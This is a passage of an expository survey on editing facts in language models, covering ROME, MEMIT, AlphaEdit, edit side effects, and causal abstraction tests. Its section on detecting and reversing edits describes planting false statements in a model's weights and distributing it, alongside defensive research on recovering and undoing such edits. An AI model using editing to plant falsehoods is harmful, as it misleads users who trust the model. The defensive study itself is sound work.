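ROME was a research tool for changing one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. For example, changing the answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change the answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark. Later editing methods still treat MLP weights as an associative memory but update them differently.

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts at once. It gives up the exact constraint and minimises the error on old and new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the corrections they need, the update is

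W′ − W = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the second moment of ordinary keys multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much weight the old pairs get. Unlike in ROME, the size of this constant affects the update. In the two-by-two example, with C₀ equal to the earlier C, MEMIT adds rows (0, 0) and (0.22, 0.89). The matrix then returns (1, 2.11) for k instead of the required (1, 3), but the outputs for the old keys change less than with ROME. This fits the finding that, with only a few edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific.

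MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first searches for the hidden state after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current state and that target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If the difference is 6 units and every update works perfectly, each layer contributes 1 unit. MEMIT recomputes the keys before each update because editing one layer changes the input to the next.

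After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an overall score of 85.8, with 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbours. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored close to 50 on all three, which is what guessing would give because each measure compares two answers. ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32. MEMIT remains a reference point for newer work, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent editors that first locate a fact and then change it.

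*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the update to directions that the stored keys do not use. It multiplies the update by a projection matrix P chosen so that P K₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the stored keys. The edited matrix then returns exactly the old value for every key in K₀. Suppose all the old keys in the two-by-two example pointed in the first direction. AlphaEdit would keep only the second direction and, ignoring a further penalty on the size of the update, would add a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). The edited matrix would return (1, 3) for (1, 1) and the same value as before for (1, 0).

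With C = diag(4, 1), as in the original example, no direction would be unused, so AlphaEdit could not change anything. Real second-moment matrices also rarely have eigenvalues of exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treated directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as unused. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the keys in their sample, which they drew from 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

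They made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, one batch after another:

| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit was much better than the alternatives on LLaMA3, but the neighbourhood score still fell by more than 21 points. The theorem about preserved keys is correct, but it does not guarantee that editing will preserve the facts people care about. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already reached 98.6 and 95.5 on the first two measures, AlphaEdit mainly improved the neighbourhood score.

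Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three scores on LLaMA3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They could not reproduce the reported consistency in longer texts, scoring 3.44 on the edited LLaMA3 where Fang and colleagues had reported 32.40. The two groups' scores also differ for the unedited model (3.55 against 24.14), so they probably computed the measure differently. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer model families, and its performance declined after about 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan also omit the second moment of ordinary keys from the formulas for ROME and MEMIT, and conclude that neither method explicitly protects existing knowledge. Both original formulas contain that term, but it protects existing knowledge only statistically.

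### Detecting and reversing an edit

Someone could use ROME to plant false statements in a model and then distribute it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked what a defender could recover from the edited weights alone, without the original matrix or any hint about the subject.

To identify the inserted object, they made their own ROME edits and trained one layer of the model to name the new object when the model contained the edited matrix. The text input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the information had to come from the matrix. They trained on 600 edited matrices and tested on others. Accuracy was 99.4% for GPT-2 XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for LLaMA3 and 91.2% for Qwen2.5. On relations absent from the training edits, accuracy was somewhat lower for every model except GPT-2 XL, and the lowest was 87.5%.

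To undo an edit, they used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from largest to smallest. ROME's update is a rank-one matrix, so if it is large enough, it should appear among the first terms. A defender can then remove those terms without knowing what the edit was about.

| Model | Original answer back after removing 1 term | Best result with up to 15 terms removed |
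|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% |
| LLaMA3 | 5.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.9% | 62.9% |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest term and the ROME update pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In LLaMA3 the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the leading terms. Removing an edit was easier than restoring the old answer. With 15 terms removed, Qwen2.5 still gave the planted answer in 24.5% of cases, the original answer in 62.6%, and neither in the rest.

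At least in GPT-2 XL, an inserted fact looks different from the facts the matrix learned in training. It dominates the matrix, whereas the original answer usually remains after the largest terms are removed.

### How many facts an MLP can hold

The limit of 6,400 keys applies to a matrix that must return an exact vector for each key. To answer correctly, a language model only needs the right object to score higher than the others. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, therefore say that an MLP stores a set of facts if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value.

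A counting argument gives a lower bound on the size of such an MLP. With F keys and M possible values, there are M^F different sets of facts, so specifying one set takes F log₂M bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log M. CounterFact has 21,919 records and 749 different objects, so specifying its facts takes about 209,000 bits. At one bit per weight (an arbitrary figure), this is about 2% of the weights in one W_proj matrix of GPT-2 XL. The bound therefore allows a single layer to hold very many facts, but it doesn't show whether training stores them there.

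Dugan and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting that trained language models store facts at a rate that grows as the bound allows. To find out how, they built MLPs from explicit formulas, without training. One part of each MLP maps each key to a short code, and a linear layer expands the code into an output that selects the right value. These MLPs needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction and scaled like trained ones. A measure of how easy the values are to tell apart explained more than 97% of the variation in required size for both constructed and trained MLPs.

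They also found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how easily the rest of a transformer can use it. When they replaced the whole MLP in one-layer transformers with one that held different facts, the models gave the new facts accurately, and loss on tokens unrelated to the facts rose by only about 3%. On the task of changing 10% of the facts, this approach scored about twice as high as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. This is promising for small models with an MLP dedicated to storing facts, but in a large language model the MLP also contributes to grammar and everything else the model does, so replacing it would probably do far more damage.

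## What a successful edit shows about where a fact is stored

After a ROME edit to one middle-layer MLP, GPT-2 XL gives the new answer, gives it for reworded prompts too, and mostly leaves neighbouring facts alone. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence for their hypothesis that such MLPs store facts. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Causal tracing picks out the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token as the place where the model recalls a fact.
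2. Changing the weights of one of these MLPs changes the fact, and the change generalises and stays specific.
3. A weight change can do this only in a layer that stores the fact.

If all three claims are true, the middle-layer MLPs store the fact. Experiments support the claims about tracing and editing, at least for GPT-2 XL, but the claim that edits work only where the model stores the fact is an assumption. The argument would still have some force if edits worked to some extent in every layer but better in a layer that stores the fact. In that case, facts with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to edit there than facts with a weak effect.

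### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced MLP contributions in windows of five layers, took the largest effect over all tokens at each layer, and divided it by the total effect. They then used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers. Their rewrite score is the gain in the false object's probability as a share of the largest possible gain. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

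At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects there tended to be slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

The choice of layer to edit with ROME explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores (R²), the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. The tracing effect therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of the rewrite score when the edited layer is already known.

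ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. The paraphrase score left more variation to explain, of which the layer accounted for 27.9%. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing contributed slightly more than it did for the rewrite score, but still little. The high rewrite scores are also a problem for the storage argument, because they mean that ROME can insert a fact at almost any tested layer.

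Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, to check whether their main result arose only because GPT-J stores part of each fact in every layer. For these facts, the tracing effect still added only 0.2 points to the explained variation. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

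The best layer to edit depends partly on how edits are scored. To check for essence drift, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to them. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, whereas editing earlier layers did better on the others. Including this measure in the average made the differences between layers smaller and moved the best range slightly towards the middle.

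### Five editing problems

Causal tracing brings back the true answer after noise has damaged the subject, whereas an edit of this kind inserts a false fact. Hase and colleagues defined four more editing problems to see whether edit success would be linked to tracing results if the two tasks were more alike. One of their prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
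|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Intact | Make a false answer ("Sweden") more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more likely |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make the true answer ("Spain") less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make the true answer more likely |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tested each editing problem with ROME, with MEMIT, and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The tracing effect was clearly linked to edit success only in Fact Forcing, and only with fine-tuning. There, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variation in edit success from 69.7% to 72.4% for one layer and from 63.4% to 66.6% for five. In the other four problems, it added at most 1.5 percentage points.

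Fact Amplification has the same target and goal as Fact Forcing, so the noisy subject must explain the difference in results. This is probably because the noise removes information about the subject, which the edit then has to supply, much as restoring a clean state does. When the subject is intact, the model already has that information, and the edit only has to change the final answer. Fact Forcing has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer "Spain" when the subject's name is scrambled. Even for Fact Forcing, the choice of layer predicted the edit's success much better than the trace did.

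### What remains of the link

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts, and these averages can agree even when the results for individual facts do not. Suppose that one fact has tracing effects of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 at layers 3, 6 and 9, and another has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The average effects are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.35, which peak at layer 6. If layer 6 is also the best layer for editing both facts, the averages agree, even though the tracing effect peaks at layer 3 for the first fact and layer 9 for the second.

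In individual traces, many of the 652 facts had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The exact peak layer is not very reliable, since it also depends on the size of the window, meaning the number of layers restored together. A ten-layer window favours layer 5 over layer 1, because the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10 and the result for layer 1 from restoring only layers 1 to 5.

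Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped identify the right token. ROME works better on average at the last subject token than elsewhere, although they note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence. Park and Jo tested token positions in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, using MEMIT to insert 500 facts at once. Edits worked best at the last subject token, remained strong at the first subject token, and were much weaker at tokens after the subject. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, and the best layers overlapped with those found by tracing but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers for each model by trying them out.

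The agreement on position may partly result from the editing method. MEMIT, like ROME, requires a key that distinguishes the subject from everything else. The state at the end of the subject's name suits this purpose, whereas later states also reflect the words of the question. These methods could therefore work best at the subject even if the fact is stored somewhere else.

A failed edit doesn't show that the location was wrong, either. Park and Jo found that edits in diffusion models failed much more often than in left-to-right models when the new answer was several tokens long. They had optimised each edit for a completely blank answer, but a diffusion model also has to complete partly filled ones. When they also optimised for these, edits at the same location recovered much of the lost performance. The problem rarely shows up on CounterFact, since only 435 of the 20,877 target answers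 they counted are longer than one LLaDA token.

To explain why ROME can insert a fact at a layer where the trace finds little, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some of them happen to do so. ROME's edit to one layer could then outweigh the contributions of the others. For example, if the other layers together add 3 units towards "Seattle", ROME can make the edited layer add 10 units towards "Paris", so the model answers "Paris" even though the old contributions are still there.

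This explanation leaves a puzzle, because later layers are trained to work with particular inputs from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues relied on Zhao and colleagues to treat middle layers as interchangeable. Hase and colleagues cite the same work for nearly the opposite claim, that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, and they do not resolve the puzzle.

Hochman and colleagues, who found alternative recall paths for about 80% of prompts, propose instead that an edit succeeds when it changes a step necessary for recall, even if the information is stored elsewhere in the model. That could explain some of the mismatch. But ROME also succeeded at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, and it's hard to believe that almost every layer is a necessary step. Testing the proposal would require editing the same facts at layers on and off their recall paths.

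### Edits at random places

A successful edit supports a claim about where a fact is stored only if edits are more likely to succeed at sites that store the fact than at sites that don't. Suppose, hypothetically, that edits succeed at 99% of the sites that store a fact and at 97% of those that don't. Someone who thinks a site has a 50% chance of storing the fact should raise that estimate to only about 50.5% after a successful edit there.

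Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They started with an existing method that uses probes to find the 16 heads whose outputs best separate true from false answers, then adds a fixed vector to each of those outputs. The edited model gave more truthful answers and remained informative. Doing the same at 16 randomly chosen heads worked much less well (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸) and often had no noticeable effect, so the evidence for localization initially looked strong.

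The comparison was unfair because the same measurements had determined both the choice of heads and the vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer true answers to false ones, but allowed only a rank-one update to the chosen heads. Editing the 16 heads picked by the probes worked about as well as editing all the heads. Editing the random heads often worked just as well.

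They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted training, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. Location still made some difference, because the other 19 did less well. But if five of 24 random heads can each match that training, success at one head can't show that truthfulness is located there.

The experiment bears on the logic of ROME, which also optimises what it inserts, but it concerns a general tendency and attention heads, so it does not directly show where a model stores facts about landmarks. Wang and Veitch point out that a successful edit trivially shows that editing that place can change the behaviour. The much stronger claim that the place is necessary, or the only one that works, needs a comparison with other places. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage when the researchers scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead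 of newly written ones, but Wang and Veitch do not regard this as rigorous evidence of localization.

### Edits that survive further tests

These comparisons counted an edit as successful if the model's answers changed as intended. Harder tests may distinguish between locations that look equally good on this measure. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned selected parts of each model to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport.

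They chose some parts by looking for components with a strong effect on the output, using causal tracing and other methods. They also looked for the MLPs that retrieve the fact, by finding the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the athlete's sport rises quickly. CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe, so they first found the components that write the answer into the output and then the MLPs that act through those components. Most of the selections had the same number of trainable parameters.

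Edits to the lookup MLPs carried over best to multiple-choice questions, a format the editing had not used. For the athletes, the share of questions on which the model chose the new sport was more than 40% higher than with any other selection. Guo and colleagues also tried to undo the edits by retraining the models on the correct sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

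Probes gave similar results. They could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited on the basis of causal tracing. Part of the difference from models with edited lookup MLPs follows from the architecture, since an edit in a late layer can't change the states in earlier ones. That explanation doesn't apply to the retraining and multiple-choice results. Guo and colleagues also compared editing the lookup MLPs with editing randomly chosen MLPs and all MLPs, so the advantage does not come merely from editing MLPs instead of attention.

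The advantage varied by task. When they changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most selections of parts to edit did about equally well, and the lookup MLPs had only a slight lead on multiple-choice questions. The retraining test was informative only for the smaller sets of athletes, because in the other tasks relearning was too easy or too hard whichever parts they had edited.

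Together with the GPT-J results, this suggests a better version of the missing premise. Edits at many locations can change a model's answer to a familiar prompt, but edits at fewer locations produce a change that also carries over to new formats and resists relearning. Such a change is better evidence that the edit reached the stored information. This evidence also favours MLPs with the role that Meng and colleagues proposed, even though causal tracing was a poor guide to finding them. Guo and colleagues used fine-tuning throughout, so their results don't show whether the same pattern holds for ROME's rank-one edits.

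### A changed fact or a changed word association

An edit can work in several formats and still change less than a person would mean by a fact. If an edit makes a model answer that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model should also answer that Rome is the capital of Canada. Similarly, an edit that changes the model's answer about who treats toothache should change its answer about who treats tooth pain. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this symmetry and for this extension to synonyms, and reports that ROME failed both tests.

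The one-way failure happens because ROME takes its key from "Canada". A prompt that begins "Rome is the capital of" produces a key for Rome, and the edit has little effect on the output for that key. The synonym failure has a related cause when the synonym is part of the answer. ROME's search raises the probability of one particular wording, and its objective does not reward other wordings with the same meaning.

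Neither failure rules out that the edited MLP stored the original association. The model might store "Canada to Ottawa" and "Ottawa to Canada" separately, in which case ROME correctly changed one and left the other alone. But if so, the layer stores a one-way link from one name to another rather than a belief from which the model can derive both sentences.

Niu and colleagues also argue that the method behind knowledge neurons works on grammar as well as facts. In the language model BERT, they found one neuron associated with the singular words "this" and "that", and another with the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities of the words but had only a limited effect on the model's top answer. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

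The grammar result doesn't establish that conclusion. An MLP could store both facts and grammatical patterns, and an editing method that works on both would not distinguish them. The symmetry and synonym tests are more relevant because they test how the model uses an edited fact. How much they count against the hypothesis depends on what "knowledge" means. If completing the prompt correctly is enough, ROME does change knowledge.

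### What should follow from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, test the consequences of an edit more systematically. They define its ripple effect as the set of other facts that a model would have to add, change or delete to stay consistent with it. Changing the country of Rome from Italy to France, for instance, would also change the country of the Colosseum. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 5,000 edits and six kinds of test, which they illustrate by giving the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

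| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Facts about the new object | Carminowe's profession is among those of Prince's siblings |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
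| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Three editing methods, tested on five models, changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the six tests of ripple effects, the changes to related facts that should follow from an edit. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to well-known entities led to more logical errors.

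Niu and colleagues report a similar result on the test that Yao and colleagues call portability. After an edit that changes the engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods succeeded on about 90% of simple rewordings but only about 50% of questions like this one.

A model might fail such questions because it can't combine two facts, regardless of how it is edited. Cohen and colleagues tried leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt. This gave the best scores on the benchmark, though still with much room for improvement. So at least some of the failures come from how the editors insert facts, not from the models' limited ability to reason with them.

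The position of the edit may be part of the reason. The phrase "the founder of Paisley Park Records" does not contain Prince's name. ROME's edit can take effect only if the model identifies the founder as Prince by the edited layer and produces a key there close to the one for his name. If the model identifies him in a later layer, the edited weights have already been applied without retrieving the new sibling.

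However, it isn't always obvious what else an edit should change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers changing the winner of a 1998 basketball award from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the edited model should also conclude that Jordan's team missed that year's finals, or that Miller played for Jordan's team. Tests based on strict logical relations, like the one between siblings, avoid most of this difficulty.

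### Damage to other facts

ROME performs poorly after many successive edits, and later studies found that edited models can lose unrelated facts and reason less well. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations between facts in a model's internal space. Nishi and colleagues studied how such damage arises in a small artificial world, where they could specify every fact and every consequence.

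Their world has 2,048 entities, arranged in three different random circles. The facts state which entity lies one to four steps away in either direction on each circle. A two-layer transformer learned to recall them with 94% to 99% accuracy, and its hidden states formed a ring that matched the order of the entities. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace one entity's neighbour with an entity a few positions further along. They measured accuracy on other facts and how much the distances between the entities' states changed. The table gives the averages for a circle that the editor was supposed to preserve.

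| Positions between old and new answer | Change in recall accuracy (points) | Relative change in distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

The last column divides the overall change in the distances by their original size, so it would be 2 if every distance tripled. Even correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Nishi and colleagues call the distortion "representation shattering" and propose that it is why editing harms other abilities. Across edits, the distortion closely predicted the loss of accuracy (r² = 0.905). The measure would also rise if an edit merely stretched the ring evenly, but their plots show the ring breaking up in the damaged models.

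One edit does not typically do this much damage in larger models, as ROME's neighbourhood scores in GPT-2 XL show. A two-layer model has few other weights that recall could depend on, so it probably exaggerates the effect. But Nishi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B when they used MEMIT to make 36 changes to the order of the months, in batches of four. One change made August the month eight months after January. The further the new answers were from the true ones, the more the edits distorted the ring of months and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test.

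One would expect this kind of damage if an edited matrix takes part in recalling many facts. ROME can add a new association to such a matrix even if there is no separate record of the old one to replace.

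## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Restoring a state or editing a matrix can show that part of a network matters for an answer, but not what that part computes. Causal abstraction tests the claim that a network carries out a particular small algorithm. The researcher specifies the algorithm and where the network should hold each of its intermediate results, then replaces one of those results with its value from another input. Each time the network's output differs from the algorithm's output under the same replacement, that counts against the claim.

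### Structural causal models

Researchers compare a network with an algorithm by describing both as structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true if X is greater than 5. X's mechanism sets it to 0, so Y is false.

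An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Setting X to 7 makes Y true, but setting Y to true leaves X at 0 because X's mechanism does not use Y. The causal model therefore represents which variable affects which, as well as which values occur together.

A neural network has this form, with activations as variables and weights and nonlinear functions as mechanisms. When GPT-2 XL processes a seven-token prompt, its 336 hidden states alone contain more than half a million numbers, while an algorithm a person can follow might have five variables. The theory of causal abstraction defines when the algorithm is a correct summary of the network.

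### When one model abstracts another

Rubenstein and colleagues gave an early definition of causal abstraction in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). According to Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, they started from a puzzle about total cholesterol, which seemed in experiments to both raise and lower the risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. Suppose each unit of LDL adds 1 to a risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts 1. Raising total cholesterol by 10 could then change the score by anything from −10 to +10, depending on how much of the increase is LDL, so a model whose only variable is total cholesterol can't predict the effect consistently.

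Rubenstein and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring an exact transformation. This consists of a translation τ from states of the detailed model to states of the simple one, and a translation ω that does the same for interventions. For every intervention *i* that ω covers, they must satisfy

τ(state of the detailed model after *i*) = state of the simple model after ω(*i*)

Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

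In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern showed that this condition allows too much, and proposed a series of stricter ones. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) illustrates the problem with a simple model that remains an exact transformation even after it has lost a causal link that it should contain. The strictest notion, which Beckers and Halpern considered the cleanest, is constructive abstraction. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use for neural networks, it has three requirements:

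1. The network's variables fall into non-overlapping cells, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover cell that the algorithm ignores.
2. Each high-level variable has a map that translates the values of its cell into values of the variable.
3. With τ and ω built from these maps, the equation above holds for every network intervention that has a high-level counterpart.

The cells and their maps form an alignment. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, a high-level model whose interventions all have low-level counterparts always allows such a division into cells. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes models that do not allow one, but they refute the conjecture only if they meet its conditions.

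### Finding the larger of two numbers

An alignment simplifies a network by ignoring some variables, merging others, and treating different values of a merged variable as the same. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three units:

- u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- u₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is half the sum of the units. On (7, 2) they are 5, 0 and 9, so the output is 7.

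They ignore u₃, merge u₁ and u₂ into one variable, and reduce it to one bit that records which number is larger. This gives the obvious algorithm of comparing the numbers and copying the larger one. Geiger and colleagues call it a constructive abstraction of the network, but it fails the third requirement.

For example, if we run the network on (1, 2) but give u₁ and u₂ the values they have on (7, 2), the bit records that the first number is larger, so the algorithm would output the first number, 1. The network outputs (5 + 0 + 3)/2 = 4, which is neither of its inputs. The merged units carry the size of the difference as well as its sign, and the output depends on the size. An algorithm that computes the distance d between the numbers and outputs (x₁ + x₂ + d)/2 does satisfy the requirement.

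Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so no test of ordinary behaviour could separate them.

### Adding three numbers

The operation in that example is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input, here (1, 2), but sets one of its internal states to the value it has on a source input, here (7, 2). The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm to predict the network's output, and compares the two outputs.

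In 2021, Geiger and colleagues explained the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, stores the sum at location L1, keeps z at location L2, and then adds the two values. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), copying the source's L1 value into the base run replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and leaves z at 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

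An output of 9 would be consistent with L1 holding only x, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. An output of 15 would mean that L1 holds the whole sum. An output of 6 would mean that the network does not use what L1 holds.

However, this pair of inputs doesn't distinguish all the possibilities, because each digit of the source is exactly 3 higher than the corresponding digit of the base. The table is based on the assumption that the rest of the network supplies whatever L1 does not hold, and it adds a second source that does distinguish them.

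| What the network takes from L1 | Output with L1 from (4, 5, 6) | Output with L1 from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

The hypothesis therefore has to hold for every pair of base and source inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The order matters because exchanging the base and source gives a different test. The researcher must also test L2 in the same way, and then replace the states at both locations at once, using a different source for each.

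Even if L1 passes every test, it may contain more than x + y, such as a copy of z that the later layers do not use. A probe might find that copy but would not show that the network ignores it. Similarly, in the three-unit network described earlier, a probe recovered x + y from an unused unit.

### Swaps that should change the output

A swap is especially informative if it should produce an answer that neither input gives on its own. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the results.

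Suppose the base input is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). Its first pair matches and its second does not, so the answer is false. The source input is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Only its second pair matches, so its answer is also false. If the source's result for the first pair replaces the base's, neither pair matches, and the answer should be true. A network would fail this test if the swap had no effect on its output or made it copy the source's answer, because it would output false in both cases.

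Most swaps in this task are less demanding. If all shapes are equally likely, a pair matches a third of the time, so the base and the source agree on whether the first pair matches in (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of cases. In those cases, the swap should not change the output. A network that solves the task without using the tested location therefore passes all of these tests, which make up 56% of the total. Only the other 44%, where the output should change, can show that the network uses the location.

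Passing a test where nothing should change is therefore weak evidence, but failing one is informative. If L1 in the addition network held the whole sum, taking its state from (2, 1, 9) during a run on (1, 2, 3) would give 12 instead of the expected 6, since x + y is 3 for both inputs. Passing these tests is the weakest evidence when there are few possible answers. But in the addition task, only 6.7% of swaps should leave the output unchanged, so an unused location would fail almost every test.

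These tests also require knowing which activations represent "match". Geiger and colleagues run the network on each input and assign the resulting activations the value that the algorithm's variable has for that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but have different values in the algorithm, the alignment fails. The tests therefore cover only internal states that some input produces, not every state a researcher could force on the network. For the shapes task, they built a network by hand to follow the algorithm. The task's 81 inputs allow 6,561 swaps for each pair of shapes and 531,441 swaps of both pairs together, and they report that the network passes all of them.

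### A test on sentence pairs

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They used MQNLI, an artificial dataset with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread", in which words like "every", "some", "no" and "not" interact in complicated ways. On the test set, a fine-tuned BERT got 88.5% right, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, got 46.3%.

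The dataset's labels come from an algorithm that works up a tree. It compares the matching words of the two sentences, then the phrases those words form, and finally the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT computes the same intermediate results.

In a simplified example, the base input is a pair of sentences in which "every baker smiles" implies "every angry baker smiles", and the first noun phrase is broader than the second. In the source input, "some angry baker smiles" implies "some baker smiles", and the first noun phrase is narrower. Swapping the source's noun-phrase relation into the base should change the answer from implication to neutral, because "every angry baker smiles" neither implies nor contradicts "every baker smiles". A network that merely copied the source's answer would fail this test because it would still answer implication.

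They tested one node of the tree at a time, at many locations in the network. For each location they took 1,000 examples the network had labelled correctly and ran a swap for each of the million ordered pairs. They did not expect every swap to succeed, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. They counted a set only if at least one of its swaps was predicted to change the output.

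For almost all nodes, these sets contained a significant share of the examples for BERT and a much smaller share for the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM's poor accuracy can't be the direct cause of this difference, because each network was tested only on examples it had got right. For the relation between the two object noun phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the object's adjective in the first sentence.

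This measure is strict in demanding success on every pair within a set. But it can still give too favourable a picture:

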